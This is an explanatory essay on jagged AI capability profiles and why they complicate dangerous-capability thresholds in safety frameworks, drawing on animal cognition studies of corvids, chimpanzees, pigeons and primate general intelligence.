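# Uneven cognitive profiles and dangerous-capability thresholds

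## What an uneven profile is and why safety thresholds depend on it

An AI system, like an animal, can be outstanding at one task and poor at another that looks no harder. This unevenness matters in practice because the companies that build the most capable models have promised to add safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. If ability does not fall on a single scale, it is harder to say when a model has reached that level and to test for it.

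Claude Fable, a line of language models from Anthropic, is a current example. In July 2026, work with Fable produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The conjecture concerns maps that turn n complex numbers into n others by polynomial formulas. Such a map is reversible near any point where a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is not zero. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero constant everywhere, polynomial formulas can reverse the whole map. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to check and that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

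Three months later, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 522 questions about photographs and video clips, such as whether a car will fit between two parked cars or why a person stops running after a bus. Twenty people got 93.1% right. Fable 5 got 34.5%, the newer Fable 5.1 got 40.8%, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%. Some of the human lead comes from the design, because a question entered the set only if reviewers agreed unanimously on the answer, and about 85% of the drafts were dropped. But the reviewers did not select questions that models failed, so the selection does not explain the models' low scores. Guo and colleagues also sorted 8,573 failed answers by cause. Misreading what the picture shows accounted for 53%, and failing to infer what it leaves out for 41%. Only 5% were errors in logical deduction, the skill closest to mathematics.

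A *capability profile* is a system's level of performance on each of a stated set of abilities or tasks. *Jaggedness* is the unevenness of that profile, usually judged against the pattern typical of humans. Fable looks jagged because it can refute a famous conjecture but can't judge a parking space, while nearly any person who can do the first can also do the second. A *spike* is an ability far above the level one would expect from the rest of the profile. The *floor* is the system's level on the weakest of the abilities considered. All four terms, and any numerical measure of jaggedness, depend on which abilities are on the list.

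### Where the idea came from

The best-known version of this observation comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in the 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers fairly easily, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old is difficult or impossible. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has been refining perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people find it hard even though it may not be intrinsically difficult. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) makes the more cautious claim that how hard a task is for people correlates weakly at best with how hard it is for machines. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but software didn't match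 people at marking out each cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that there is a pattern. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he points out that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or picking hit songs. Researchers rarely discuss either group because they find them uninteresting. They focus on the tasks where people and machines differ, and among those, difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are bound to be negatively correlated.

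This objection seems right if the paradox is meant as a law, and it also applies to jaggedness, because someone who collects striking failures can make any model look as jagged as they like. It has less force against the weaker claim that matters for safety testing, since a handful of clear cases is enough to show that human difficulty is sometimes a bad guide to what a model can do.

The word "jagged" came from a study of office work, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023). In 2023, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group took part in its experiment, which used the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 available that April. The paper describes a boundary between tasks on which AI help improves people's work and tasks on which it makes the work worse. The boundary is jagged because tasks that seem equally hard to the worker can fall on either side of it.

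The team randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus a short introduction to writing prompts. About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a niche market, a job split into 18 tasks that GPT-4 handled well in pretests. Those with AI completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and produced answers that human graders scored about 32% higher. The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet they received looked complete, but notes from interviews with company insiders held details that changed the answer. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received the prompting introduction. Write-ups by consultants who used AI still scored higher for coherence.

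The study has limits as evidence about models. The team designed the brand task to be hard for GPT-4, so while the experiment shows that the boundary exists and that skilled people fail to see it, it gives little evidence of how common such tasks are. It also measured people working with a model rather than the model alone. GPT-4 is also long out of date. By the time the paper appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026, Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute (2026) was already presenting it as a look back.

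Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, now thinks that the model's jaggedness is no longer a matter of simple errors. The article calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. Asked to rebuild a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, Fable produced a site in which Mollick found no major mistakes. But the first version was joyless, the second was childish, and the model noticed neither problem by itself. Mollick's view of the errors seems to conflict with the parked-car result, although the two findings may be compatible. Mollick mostly tested writing, research and code, while Guo and colleagues tested pictures, and their results stop at Fable 5.1.

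Such gaps can also close quickly. The best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, scored 13.3% at the test's launch in September 2025. A year later the best score was 66.7%, compared with 89.1% for people (Illingworth, 2026, *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*). Mollick argued in an earlier essay, *The Shape of AI*, on the blog One Useful Thing, that a single weakness often holds back a whole range of work, and that abilities seem to jump when a laboratory fixes it. A profile therefore describes a model at one date and may be a poor guide to the next version.

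### How a safety framework works

A *safety framework* is a developer's published commitment to test for dangerous capabilities and act on the results. The developer first names a capability that could lead to severe harm, most often help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, or the automation of AI research. It then sets a *capability threshold*, the level of that capability at which it must add new safeguards or halt. Next, it tests whether its models have reached the threshold. Finally, it acts on the result, for instance by guarding the model against theft, restricting what users can do with it, or stopping its release.

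METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of twelve companies. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. These counts date from December 2025, and companies revise their policies often. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to defining measurable risk tiers by what a model can do.

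The testing step relies on three further ideas, and harmless examples show how each works.

A *proxy test* is a safer or cheaper task whose result stands in for a dangerous task that a developer cannot test directly, such as building a weapon with a model's help. Suppose the dangerous task were the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid to put them in order. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) describes a small language model trained on a million worked solutions to randomly scrambled boards. The model solved 99.9% of new scrambled boards but failed when given a board one move from finished, and it put a probability of over 97% on its wrong first moves. It failed because it had seen almost no easy boards in training. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution.

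A tester who was not allowed to use scrambled boards might well choose the one-move board as a proxy, and would then conclude that the model cannot play. That conclusion depends on the *ordering assumption*, which is that tasks can be ranked so that a model that fails an easier task will fail every harder one. Bhatia's toy model was trained on only one puzzle, while large models learn from far more varied material, so the example shows that the assumption can fail but not how often it does.

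*Elicitation* means prompting, equipping or further training a model so that a test shows the best it can do. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a test showed and what the same model could do with better elicitation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of results for the same model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with software that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 98.6% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, a gap of about 36 points.

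It can be larger still. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had the older GPT-5.6 Sol write each game's rules as a program and test that program against what happened in the game. Its score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35% with no change to the model. Some of that gain came from rerunning games with low scores and keeping the better result. Even so, the result is a concern for safety frameworks, because a low score may reflect the tester's software more than the model. METR found that two of the nine companies with thresholds had made no commitment to full elicitation.

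*Uplift* is how much more a person achieves with a model than with other available tools. Thresholds for biological weapons usually refer to it in some form. The experiment with consultants measured uplift in a harmless setting by comparing similar people with and without GPT-4. On the shoe task, access to GPT-4 alone raised the average grade from 4.38 to 5.68 out of 10. On the brand task, it lowered the share of correct answers by 14 percentage points. Uplift was positive on one task and negative on the other, so testing only one would have given a misleading picture of the other.

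### Whether a threshold needs a single number

The *single-scale assumption* is that one number ranks systems well enough for us to tell what each can do in any domain. Arguments about uneven systems often confuse whether this assumption is true with whether a particular threshold works only if it is true.

The questions can have different answers. A developer who tests directly for skill at cyberattacks, and adds safeguards when the score is high, doesn't need a view about the model's general intelligence, so this rule would still work even if the single-scale assumption were quite wrong. Conversely, one number might describe most models well and still be a bad basis for a safety decision, if the rare model that departs from the pattern is the dangerous one.

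Two invented models make the difference concrete. Each has a score from 0 to 100 on five abilities.

| Ability | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing software | 60 | 75 |
| Mathematics | 60 | 65 |
| Planning biology experiments | 60 | 90 |
| Managing a long project | 60 | 45 |
| Judging photographs | 60 | 25 |
| **Average** | **60** | **60** |

Suppose a framework requires safeguards once a model scores 80 at planning biology experiments. A direct test of that skill correctly identifies that B needs safeguards and A does not, regardless of their average scores.

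But direct tests are slow and expensive, so suppose that the developer runs them only when a model's average passes 70. This is a *general trigger*, a rule that starts testing or safeguards when an overall measure passes a set value. Neither model reaches 70, so the developer releases B without safeguards. If the developer lowers the trigger to 50, both models get tested, and the only drawback is some wasted effort on A. An average can therefore be a useful alarm if the trigger is low enough, but it would be reckless to treat a low average as proof of safety. People can make a similar mistake about B because of its floor. Someone who watches it misjudge photographs may decide that it is too weak to be any help in a laboratory.

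Real models can tie in this way too. The research group Epoch AI publishes a *capability index*, which gives each model a single score computed from its results on many benchmarks. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the index with roughly equal scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports what happened when Epoch gave both models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Neither met the standard Epoch expects of employees, and Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable. One organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, but the gap is wide for two models with nearly the same index score.

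How low a general trigger has to be depends on what else the developer knows. If the developer knows only that five scores average *m*, a single ability could in principle account for their entire sum, 5*m*. To be certain that no ability has reached 80, the developer would need an average below 80/5, or 16. With twenty abilities, the average would have to be below 4, and no model worth releasing would score that low.

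A usable trigger therefore has to be based on evidence that abilities rise together. If every earlier model had scored within 10 points of its own average at planning biology experiments, an average below 70 would seem to rule out a biology score of 80. The trigger could have been set at 70 for this reason. It would have worked for every model before B, but B's biology score is 30 points above its average.

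## Animals that excel at one kind of task

Model B is invented, but comparative psychologists, who study how mental abilities differ between species, know many animals with uneven profiles. Some beat their close relatives at a particular task, and a few seem to beat people. These results are harder to interpret, because the winner may have an ability that the loser lacks, but it may also have had more practice, or the test may suit it better, for example in the food on offer or the length of the wait.

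Voudouris, writing for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, retells a story from 1892 about a cat that opened a latched door. It hung from the handle with one paw, pressed the thumb-piece with the other and pushed off the doorpost with its hind legs. The cat may have understood the latch, copied people, or hit on the movements by trial and error. Watching it open the same door again wouldn't show which, but testing it on a slightly different door might. A cat that understood latches could probably open the new door, and one that had learned by trial and error probably couldn't. For the same reason, in the most useful experiments below, researchers changed the task and checked whether the same animal still won.

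### Nutcrackers and jays

Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crow, lives high in the mountains of the American West. In autumn it buries tens of thousands of pine seeds in thousands of places, and it depends on them through winter and spring. Balda and Kamil, in *Linking Life Zones, Life History Traits, Ecology, and Spatial Cognition*, compare it with three other seed-storing birds from the same part of Arizona. The pinyon jay also relies heavily on stored seeds. The western scrub jay and the Mexican jay live lower, where winters are milder, and rely on them less. A nutcracker can carry up to 95 pinyon seeds in a pouch under its tongue and fly 22 kilometres with them, while a scrub jay carries three to five and rarely goes further than one kilometre. Balda and Kamil predicted that the nutcracker and the pinyon jay, which most need their stores, would have the best memory for places.

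They tested this in a room whose raised floor had 180 holes, each of which they could plug or fill with sand. A bird hid seeds in the sand and came back a week later, after the experimenters had swept away all signs of digging. Nutcrackers and pinyon jays found their seeds more accurately than scrub jays, whether 90 holes were open or only 15, which left a bird little freedom to pick convenient spots. In a later experiment with all four species and waits of 10 to 250 days, nutcrackers and pinyon jays again did better than the other two.

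The pinyon jays had put their seeds close together, so they might have succeeded by remembering only the general area and digging around in it. In a follow-up experiment, researchers opened just 36 evenly spaced holes, which should have prevented clumping, and then presented each hiding place as one of four holes in a square. A bird that guessed would make 1.5 errors per square on average. The jays made about 0.75, and they did no better when they had enough holes to clump their seeds.

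A broader worry was that burying and digging might suit some species better than others. Kamil, Balda and Olson (1994), in *Performance of Four Seed-Caching Corvid Species in the Radial-Arm Maze Analog*, call such details of a test "contextual variables". No single experiment can exclude them all, so the team gave the same species very different tasks to see whether the ranking stayed the same.

Researchers tested six birds from each of four species (nutcrackers, pinyon jays, scrub jays and Mexican jays) in a room with 12 holes in a circle. Each bird first emptied four open holes of buried food. When it returned five minutes later, eight holes were open, the four it had emptied and four new ones with food, so guessing would give 50% correct. All four species started at about the same level. Over 60 sessions the nutcrackers and pinyon jays came to perform better than the other two species,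 although only the nutcrackers learned significantly faster than both the scrub jays and the Mexican jays.

The conditions were not quite equal, because nutcrackers and pinyon jays worked for pine seeds and the other two species for mealworms. Practice can't explain the nutcrackers' lead, since none of them had been in an experiment before, whereas half the scrub jays and all the Mexican jays had. Later, when the wait varied unpredictably from day to day, the species differed after 5 minutes and after an hour, but not after three hours or five. One would expect the reverse from birds that live on months-old memories. Kamil and colleagues' best guess was that nutcrackers and pinyon jays take in locations better but also forget them faster, at least in this task.

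The most informative comparison comes from *Performance of 4 Seed-Caching Corvid Species in Operant Tests* (Olson, 1995), which tested birds in a small chamber with a screen. The first test measured memory for colour. A red or green spot appeared, the bird pecked it, and the screen went blank. The bird then walked to the back of the chamber and pecked a yellow light. When it returned, the screen showed a red spot and a green one, and the bird got food if it pecked the colour it had not just seen. Each correct answer lengthened the wait on later trials by 0.1 seconds, and each mistake shortened it by 0.2 seconds. The wait therefore settled at the length where the bird was right about two times in three, and Olson used that length to measure memory.

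The species did not differ significantly on this test, so their order carries little weight, but it was new. The two jays that live in permanent flocks, the pinyon and the Mexican, did best, and the nutcrackers scored about as low as the scrub jays. The same birds then took an almost identical test in which they had to remember where a spot had appeared instead of its colour. The nutcrackers did far better than all three jays.

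Balda and Kamil argue that neither general intelligence nor a general ability to cope with cages and experimenters can explain this, since either should have produced the same ranking on both tests. Sharper eyesight does not seem to explain it either. In *The fine-grained spatial abilities of three seed-caching corvids* (Gibson and Kamil, 2005), birds judged the distance between two marks on a screen, and the pinyon jays and scrub jays made the finer distinctions.

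The argument is good but incomplete, because a test that finds no difference may not be sensitive enough to detect one. A task on which nutcrackers do worse would be more convincing evidence. Bond, Kamil and Balda (2007), in *Serial reversal learning and the evolution of behavioral flexibility*, found one. They taught birds that one of two stimuli brought food, then swapped the rewards, and repeated this many times. Pinyon jays made fewer errors after each swap than nutcrackers or scrub jays did, whether the stimuli were colours or locations. Faster initial learning did not explain the difference. Nutcrackers also did worse in an experiment on watching other birds hide seeds. They were the most accurate of three species at finding seeds they had hidden themselves, but they could not find seeds they had watched another nutcracker hide. Pinyon jays and Mexican jays found a companion's seeds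 as accurately as the companion did.

One study that doesn't fit is *A comparison of four corvid species in a working and reference memory* (Gould-Beierle, 2000), which used a maze where some food locations changed from trial to trial and others stayed fixed. Pinyon jays and scrub jays beat nutcrackers on both kinds of location. Gould-Beierle suggests that the birds may have used different search strategies, or that working and reference memory interfered with each other. The nutcracker still seems to have a special ability, since its advantage appeared in three quite different set-ups and practice didn't produce it, but "spatial memory" is probably too broad a name for it.

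### Ayumu's memory for numerals

The most famous case of an animal beating people at a mental task is much weaker. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007) taught three chimpanzee mothers and their young at Kyoto University to touch the numerals 1 to 9 on a screen in ascending order. In the main test, five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, appeared in random positions, and white squares soon covered them. The chimpanzee then had to touch the squares in ascending order of the hidden numerals. Guessing would succeed once in 120 attempts on average.

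The numerals stayed visible for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds. The shortest time is too brief to look around the screen. Ayumu, the best of the young chimpanzees, answered correctly about 79% of the time at 210 milliseconds, no worse than at the longer exposures. Nine university students got steadily worse as the time shrank, and at 210 milliseconds none came close to Ayumu. But Ayumu's mother, Ai, who had been the first chimpanzee to learn to use numerals to label quantities, scored below the human average. The remarkable score came from one young chimpanzee, and headlines about chimpanzees in general went further than that result.

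The students also had very little practice. Each did one session of 50 trials, whereas each chimpanzee did ten sessions after long training with numerals, which the young ones had begun at age four. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, let two people practise the task, and both reached Ayumu's accuracy. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson made the same objection in 2010 and also found that people catch up with practice. Ayumu's level accuracy across exposure times from the first session of the test doesn't answer the objection, because by then he had already done a great many trials of a similar game in which the numerals vanished after the first touch.

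Two people are a small sample, but Roberts and Quillinan's *The Chimp Challenge* reports results from about 170, who played some 16,500 rounds of an online version of the test. Sixty-six of them came within 5% of Ayumu's score on five numerals at 210 milliseconds or less. This is weaker support for the practice explanation than it looks. It is partly circular, because Roberts and Quillinan had selected players who got over 75% of their five-numeral rounds right. Their game was also easier, because it always showed consecutive numerals starting at 1, so players could work out some of them by elimination.

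People did badly with more numerals. The online players completed 75 of 2,347 attempts with nine numerals, about 3%, and the best player managed 18%. Matsuzawa has reported chimpanzees that were right 80% of the time with eight numerals at 210 milliseconds. Roberts and Quillinan conclude that Ayumu is still better than people. They may be right, but half of their players did 24 rounds or fewer, so the results are weak evidence of what a person could do after years of training.

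Matsuzawa proposed a trade-off in which the meanings people attach to symbols take up memory that a chimpanzee can use for the image. If so, people should do better with symbols that mean nothing to them. Roberts and Quillinan tested colours, arrows and made-up signs, and players got about 10% fewer right per round than with numerals. This result doesn't support the trade-off, but it isn't decisive, because the unfamiliar signs may have been harder for other reasons.

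Other tests of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, don't put chimpanzees ahead of adults either. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) estimates that an adult human can hold about seven items and a chimpanzee about two, give or take one, which would be the level of a child of four or five. *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*, published in The Conversation, gives higher figures for chimpanzees. In a task where they had to avoid boxes they had already searched, the best remembered at least four items, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven. So the gap that Inoue and Matsuzawa published seems to be due to different amounts of practice. It is still unclear whether Ayumu has a special ability that shows only with eight or nine numerals.

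### Pigeons and the three doors

In the Monty Hall problem, a prize lies behind one of three doors. The player picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other two to show that it is empty. The player can then stay or switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times in three, because the first pick is wrong two times in three, and whenever it is wrong the prize is behind the remaining door. Most people stay, usually because they think the odds are now even.

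Walter Herbranson and Julia Schroeder gave pigeons a version of this game in *Are Birds Smarter Than Mathematicians?* (2010). Three lit keys represented the doors, and grain was the prize. A pigeon pecked one key, one of the other two went dark, and the pigeon chose between the two still lit. On the first day the six birds switched on 36% of trials. After about a month they switched on 96%. Students who played a similar game for 200 trials were switching only about two-thirds of the time by the end.

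A player who switches on a share *s* of trials wins (2/3)*s* + (1/3)(1 − *s*) of them. A player who switches 96% of the time therefore wins about 65% of games, close to the maximum of 67%. One who switches two-thirds of the time wins about 56%.

A pigeon can reach the better score without understanding anything about the host. It only needs a running estimate of how often each action is rewarded, which it raises after a win and lowers after a loss. The estimate for switching drifts towards 2/3 and the estimate for staying drifts towards 1/3, so a bird that picks the action with the higher estimate ends up switching nearly always. When Herbranson and Schroeder changed the odds in some experiments so that switching was no longer the better choice, the pigeons adjusted their behaviour to suit. Tracking rewards would produce this adjustment, whereas understanding the original puzzle would have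 given a bird no special advantage.

People can also track payoffs, but other habits seem to get in the way. One is the belief that two remaining doors must have even odds, which makes a run of losses look like bad luck. Another is *probability matching*, in which people choose each option about as often as it pays instead of always choosing the better one. Switching pays two times in three, and the students' final rate of switching was close to that, as matching would predict. Perhaps they would have switched more with further practice, though 200 trials had already given them many chances to notice that switching pays twice as often as staying.

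The task probably suited the pigeons. A simple rule works best when a task is repeated and rewards are immediate, and in those conditions a theory can do harm. The pigeons would lose their advantage if the game were played only once, because they began by switching less than half the time, whereas a person who works out the probabilities can get it right on the first try.

### Apes and young children on the same tests

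All three cases so far began with an animal that was unusually good at something. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues instead gave one long set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half, to see on which tests their scores would differ.

Some tests were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as it moved, judging which of two amounts was larger, or working out which tool would do a job. The rest were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution, using a pointing gesture, or telling what another person was trying to do. If human intelligence were just more of what apes have, the children should have outscored the apes on both kinds.

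Herrmann and colleagues gave physical and social tests to young children, chimpanzees and orangutans. On the physical tests, children and chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and orangutans 59%. On the social tests, children got about 74%, compared with 36% for chimpanzees and 33% for orangutans. Herrmann and colleagues took this as evidence that young children have a special set of skills for learning from others, and that these skills later help them overtake apes in everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* cites the study for the similarity between humans and chimpanzees in physical skills such as tool use.

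The tester was always a human, so the children were dealing with a member of their own species and the apes were not. Frans de Waal and colleagues raised this objection in a letter to *Science* in 2008. If human testers had merely made the apes nervous or inattentive, they should have done worse on the physical tests too, but the chimpanzees matched the children there. The objection still applies to the social tests, where the subject has to understand the tester. An ape that is good at reading other apes might be poor at reading a person, and its score would not distinguish it from an ape that is poor at reading both.

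Practice is hard to separate from ability in these results, because the toddlers had spent two and a half years among people who point and demonstrate. The study also compared apes with children of only one age. The toddlers tied with the apes on the physical tests, but school-age children would be expected to do better. The study is still good evidence that young children differ from apes in their pattern of strengths and weaknesses as well as in their overall level of ability. It is weaker evidence about how large the social gap would be on a test that was fair to both.

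### Double dissociations

A *double dissociation* is a pair of results in which A beats B on one task and B beats A on another. The term comes from neuropsychology, where researchers compare patients with different brain injuries to learn which abilities can fail separately. Unlike one impressive feat, a double dissociation conflicts with ranking A and B on a single scale.

Suppose that each species has a single level of ability, θ, and that its score on any task is a function *f*(θ) that never falls as θ rises, though the function can differ between tasks. If species A beats species B on one task but loses to it on another, A's θ would have to be both higher and lower than B's, so a single θ for each species can't account for both results.

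One outstanding score is compatible with a single scale. If all we knew about chimpanzees and students was Ayumu's score, we could place Ayumu higher. A win on one task and a tie on another, like the nutcrackers' results on location and colour, also fits a single scale, because the second task might have been too crude to show a real difference. That explanation is harder to apply to Herrmann's results. The physical tests were sensitive enough to separate orangutans from chimpanzees, so a defender of a single scale would have to explain why they did not separate chimpanzees from children.

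Nutcrackers are better than pinyon jays at remembering where a spot appeared on a screen, but pinyon jays are better at adjusting when the rewards change places. These results come from separate studies, so a difference in procedure could still explain one of them. But a general difference in cleverness or tameness can't explain both, because it would favour the same species in each experiment.

People beat chimpanzees and pigeons at many other tasks, so any task at which the animal genuinely beats people completes a double dissociation. The practice objection to Ayumu therefore matters a great deal, because if trained people match Ayumu, there is no crossover left to explain. For the pigeons' win, the cause matters less than how the ranking will be used. The win does not show that pigeons have a faculty for probability that people lack, but a general ranking would have wrongly predicted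 who would win more grain or points in that game.

A double dissociation rules out only a ranking that holds for every task. Abilities might still be correlated across species, and a ranking could be right about most pairs of animals on most tasks while being wrong about these two birds.

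## Whether animal abilities share a general factor

To find out how closely animals' abilities are correlated, researchers look for a *general factor*, a statistic that summarises how far scores on different tests rise and fall together across the individuals, species or models tested. The factor is large if the same species tend to do well on every test, and small if different species do well on different tests.

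The usual method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between subjects. When every pair of *k* tests has the same positive correlation *r*, this sum captures a share of the variation equal to (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. Five tests that correlate at 0.6 give 68%. Five uncorrelated tests still give 20%, so the percentage means little without knowing the number of tests.

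### The case against one ranking

The oldest single ranking is the *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature, which runs from the simplest creatures up to humans. In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell argued that psychologists still relied on it. A researcher might test a goldfish, a rat, a cat and a monkey and present the results as steps in the evolution of intelligence, even though none of these animals descended from another. They belong to separate branches of the evolutionary tree, so their scores don't form a historical sequence.

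This argument refutes the ladder as a history of intelligence, but it doesn't rule out ranking animals in other ways. Ranking them by running speed, for example, doesn't imply that the slow ones are ancestors of the fast ones. The ladder idea has also persisted despite the criticism. Barton and Barrett (2025) point out in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* that researchers write of "higher" and "advanced" cognition but not of advanced metabolism, and that they ask whether crows are feathered apes but never whether humans are wingless crows.

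In 1982, the psychologist Euan Macphail argued that there was too little evidence to reject the null hypothesis that all vertebrates other than humans have the same intelligence. He reached this conclusion after allowing for contextual variables, such as how well an animal sees the stimulus or how much it wants the food.

The hypothesis is hard to refute because there is always another contextual variable to exclude. It is also doubtful that "no difference" should be the default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a statistical null hypothesis has a special status because of how experiments and significance tests work, and that a broad claim about animal minds doesn't have that status.

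Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020), in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, argue that there is no "one cognition". They discuss chimpanzees, dogs and New Caledonian crows to show that skills need not be linked, and warn against treating evidence for one skill as evidence for another. They want researchers to expect "multiple cognitions until proven otherwise". That seems like sensible advice for designing studies, but as a default assumption it needs evidence as much as Macphail's does.

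These critics can't all be right. If Macphail is right, animals don't have different intellectual profiles, and the nutcracker's memory must have another explanation. Evidence for a general factor that separates species would also count against Macphail.

### Evidence from primates

The strongest such evidence comes from primates. For *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) searched more than 4,000 articles spanning 75 years for reports of primates inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools and extracting hidden food. They took counts of deception from an existing collection. They adjusted the counts for the number of publications on each species, because well-studied species have more reports.

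Across 62 species, all five measures were positively correlated. The ten pairwise correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.74, and a single component accounted for 65% of the variance. Related species are alike partly because they inherited the same traits, so the 62 species are not independent pieces of evidence. When Reader and colleagues allowed for ancestry, the share fell to 53%, still far above the 20% that five unrelated measures would give.

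Primates' scores on this general factor don't form a ladder from lemurs to monkeys to apes. Apes had the highest average, but lemurs and their relatives did not score significantly below monkeys, and high scores seem to have evolved separately in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes.

Counts of published reports are an odd measure of intelligence, because people who expect apes to be clever may be quicker to report clever behavior in them. But the pattern was much the same without great apes, and it agreed to some extent with laboratory results. In *Do some taxa have better domain general cognition than others*, Deaner and colleagues (2006) had pooled results from nine kinds of experiment, including detour puzzles and tests of tool use, on 24 groups of primates. Their overall scores shared 36% of their variance with those of Reader and colleagues, or 23% after allowing for ancestry.

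The fullest defence of the idea is a review by Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), *The evolution of general intelligence*. It reports that Deaner's general factor correctly predicted 85% of the species rankings. It also cites a later analysis in which one factor explained 62% of the variance between primate species, but that analysis used largely the same reports as Reader and colleagues, so it adds little independent support.

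*The evolution of self-control*, by MacLean and colleagues (2014), tested 36 species, ranging well beyond primates, on two problems in which the obvious action is wrong. In one, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube, then had to do the same with a transparent tube instead of reaching straight for the food. In the other, it repeatedly found food in one container, then watched a person move the food to another. Species with larger brains in absolute terms tended to do better. Among primates, species with more varied diets also did better, while social group size made little difference. Reader and colleagues found no link between group size and their general factor either.

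Two tests of self-control show that one ability can increase with something as simple as brain size across very different animals, but they can't establish a general factor. It is less clear what the primate factor consists of. Dexterous hands, for example, could help a monkey use tools and extract food, raising two of the five scores without making the monkey smarter in general. Dexterity seems less likely to explain the 0.54 correlation between deception and social learning.

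These results are consistent with the birds having changed places. If one component explains 65% of the variance, the remaining 35% can reflect specific abilities as well as measurement error.

### Within a species and across species

Burkart and colleagues use *g* for a general factor among individuals of one species and *G* for one among the averages of different species. An animal's score on a task is its species' average plus its own deviation from that average. *G* depends on how the averages correlate across tasks, and *g* depends on how the deviations correlate. Either set of correlations can be strong when the other is absent.

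The invented scores below illustrate this for two animals from each species. Each bracket gives one animal's memory score, then its tool-use score.

| Species | *G* without *g* | *g* without *G* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | (15, 25) and (25, 15) | (75, 15) and (85, 25) |
| Q | (45, 55) and (55, 45) | (45, 45) and (55, 55) |
| R | (75, 85) and (85, 75) | (15, 75) and (25, 85) |

In the middle column, the species averages are 20, 50 and 80 on both tests, so R scores highest on both and P lowest. Yet within each species, the animal with the better memory is worse with tools. In the right-hand column, one animal of each pair does better on both tests, but P is the best species at memory and the worst at tool use.

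Real animals could produce either pattern. If one species had a specialized mechanism for memory, another had that and one for tools, and a third had both and one for social learning, the three would form a neat ranking and satisfy the ordering assumption without having any general ability. Burkart and colleagues think this unlikely, because there would then be no reason for *G* to correlate with control of attention and impulses or, arguably, with brain size. The point about brain size seems weak, since a species with more mechanisms would presumably need a larger brain.

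Mice provide the best evidence for *g*. In most of the studies that Burkart and colleagues review, one factor explains 30 to 40% of the variation between individual mice, compared with around 40% in people. In one study of 43 mice, the factor was unrelated to general activity, physical ability or direct measures of fear, so it doesn't just reflect boldness or athleticism. Mice that scored high on it also did better on tests of reasoning.

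The evidence from chimpanzees is more confusing. In 2010, Herrmann and colleagues reanalyzed the scores of their chimpanzees and two-year-olds and found more than one factor in each group. The result for the children is surprising, because *g* in people is among psychology's most frequently replicated findings. William Hopkins and colleagues then gave 13 of the same 16 tasks to 99 chimpanzees and reported a *g* factor, which also appeared when they retested 86 of the animals two years later. But the general factor appeared only when the analysis left out an optional step called rotation, which redraws the factors so that each test belongs mainly to one of them.

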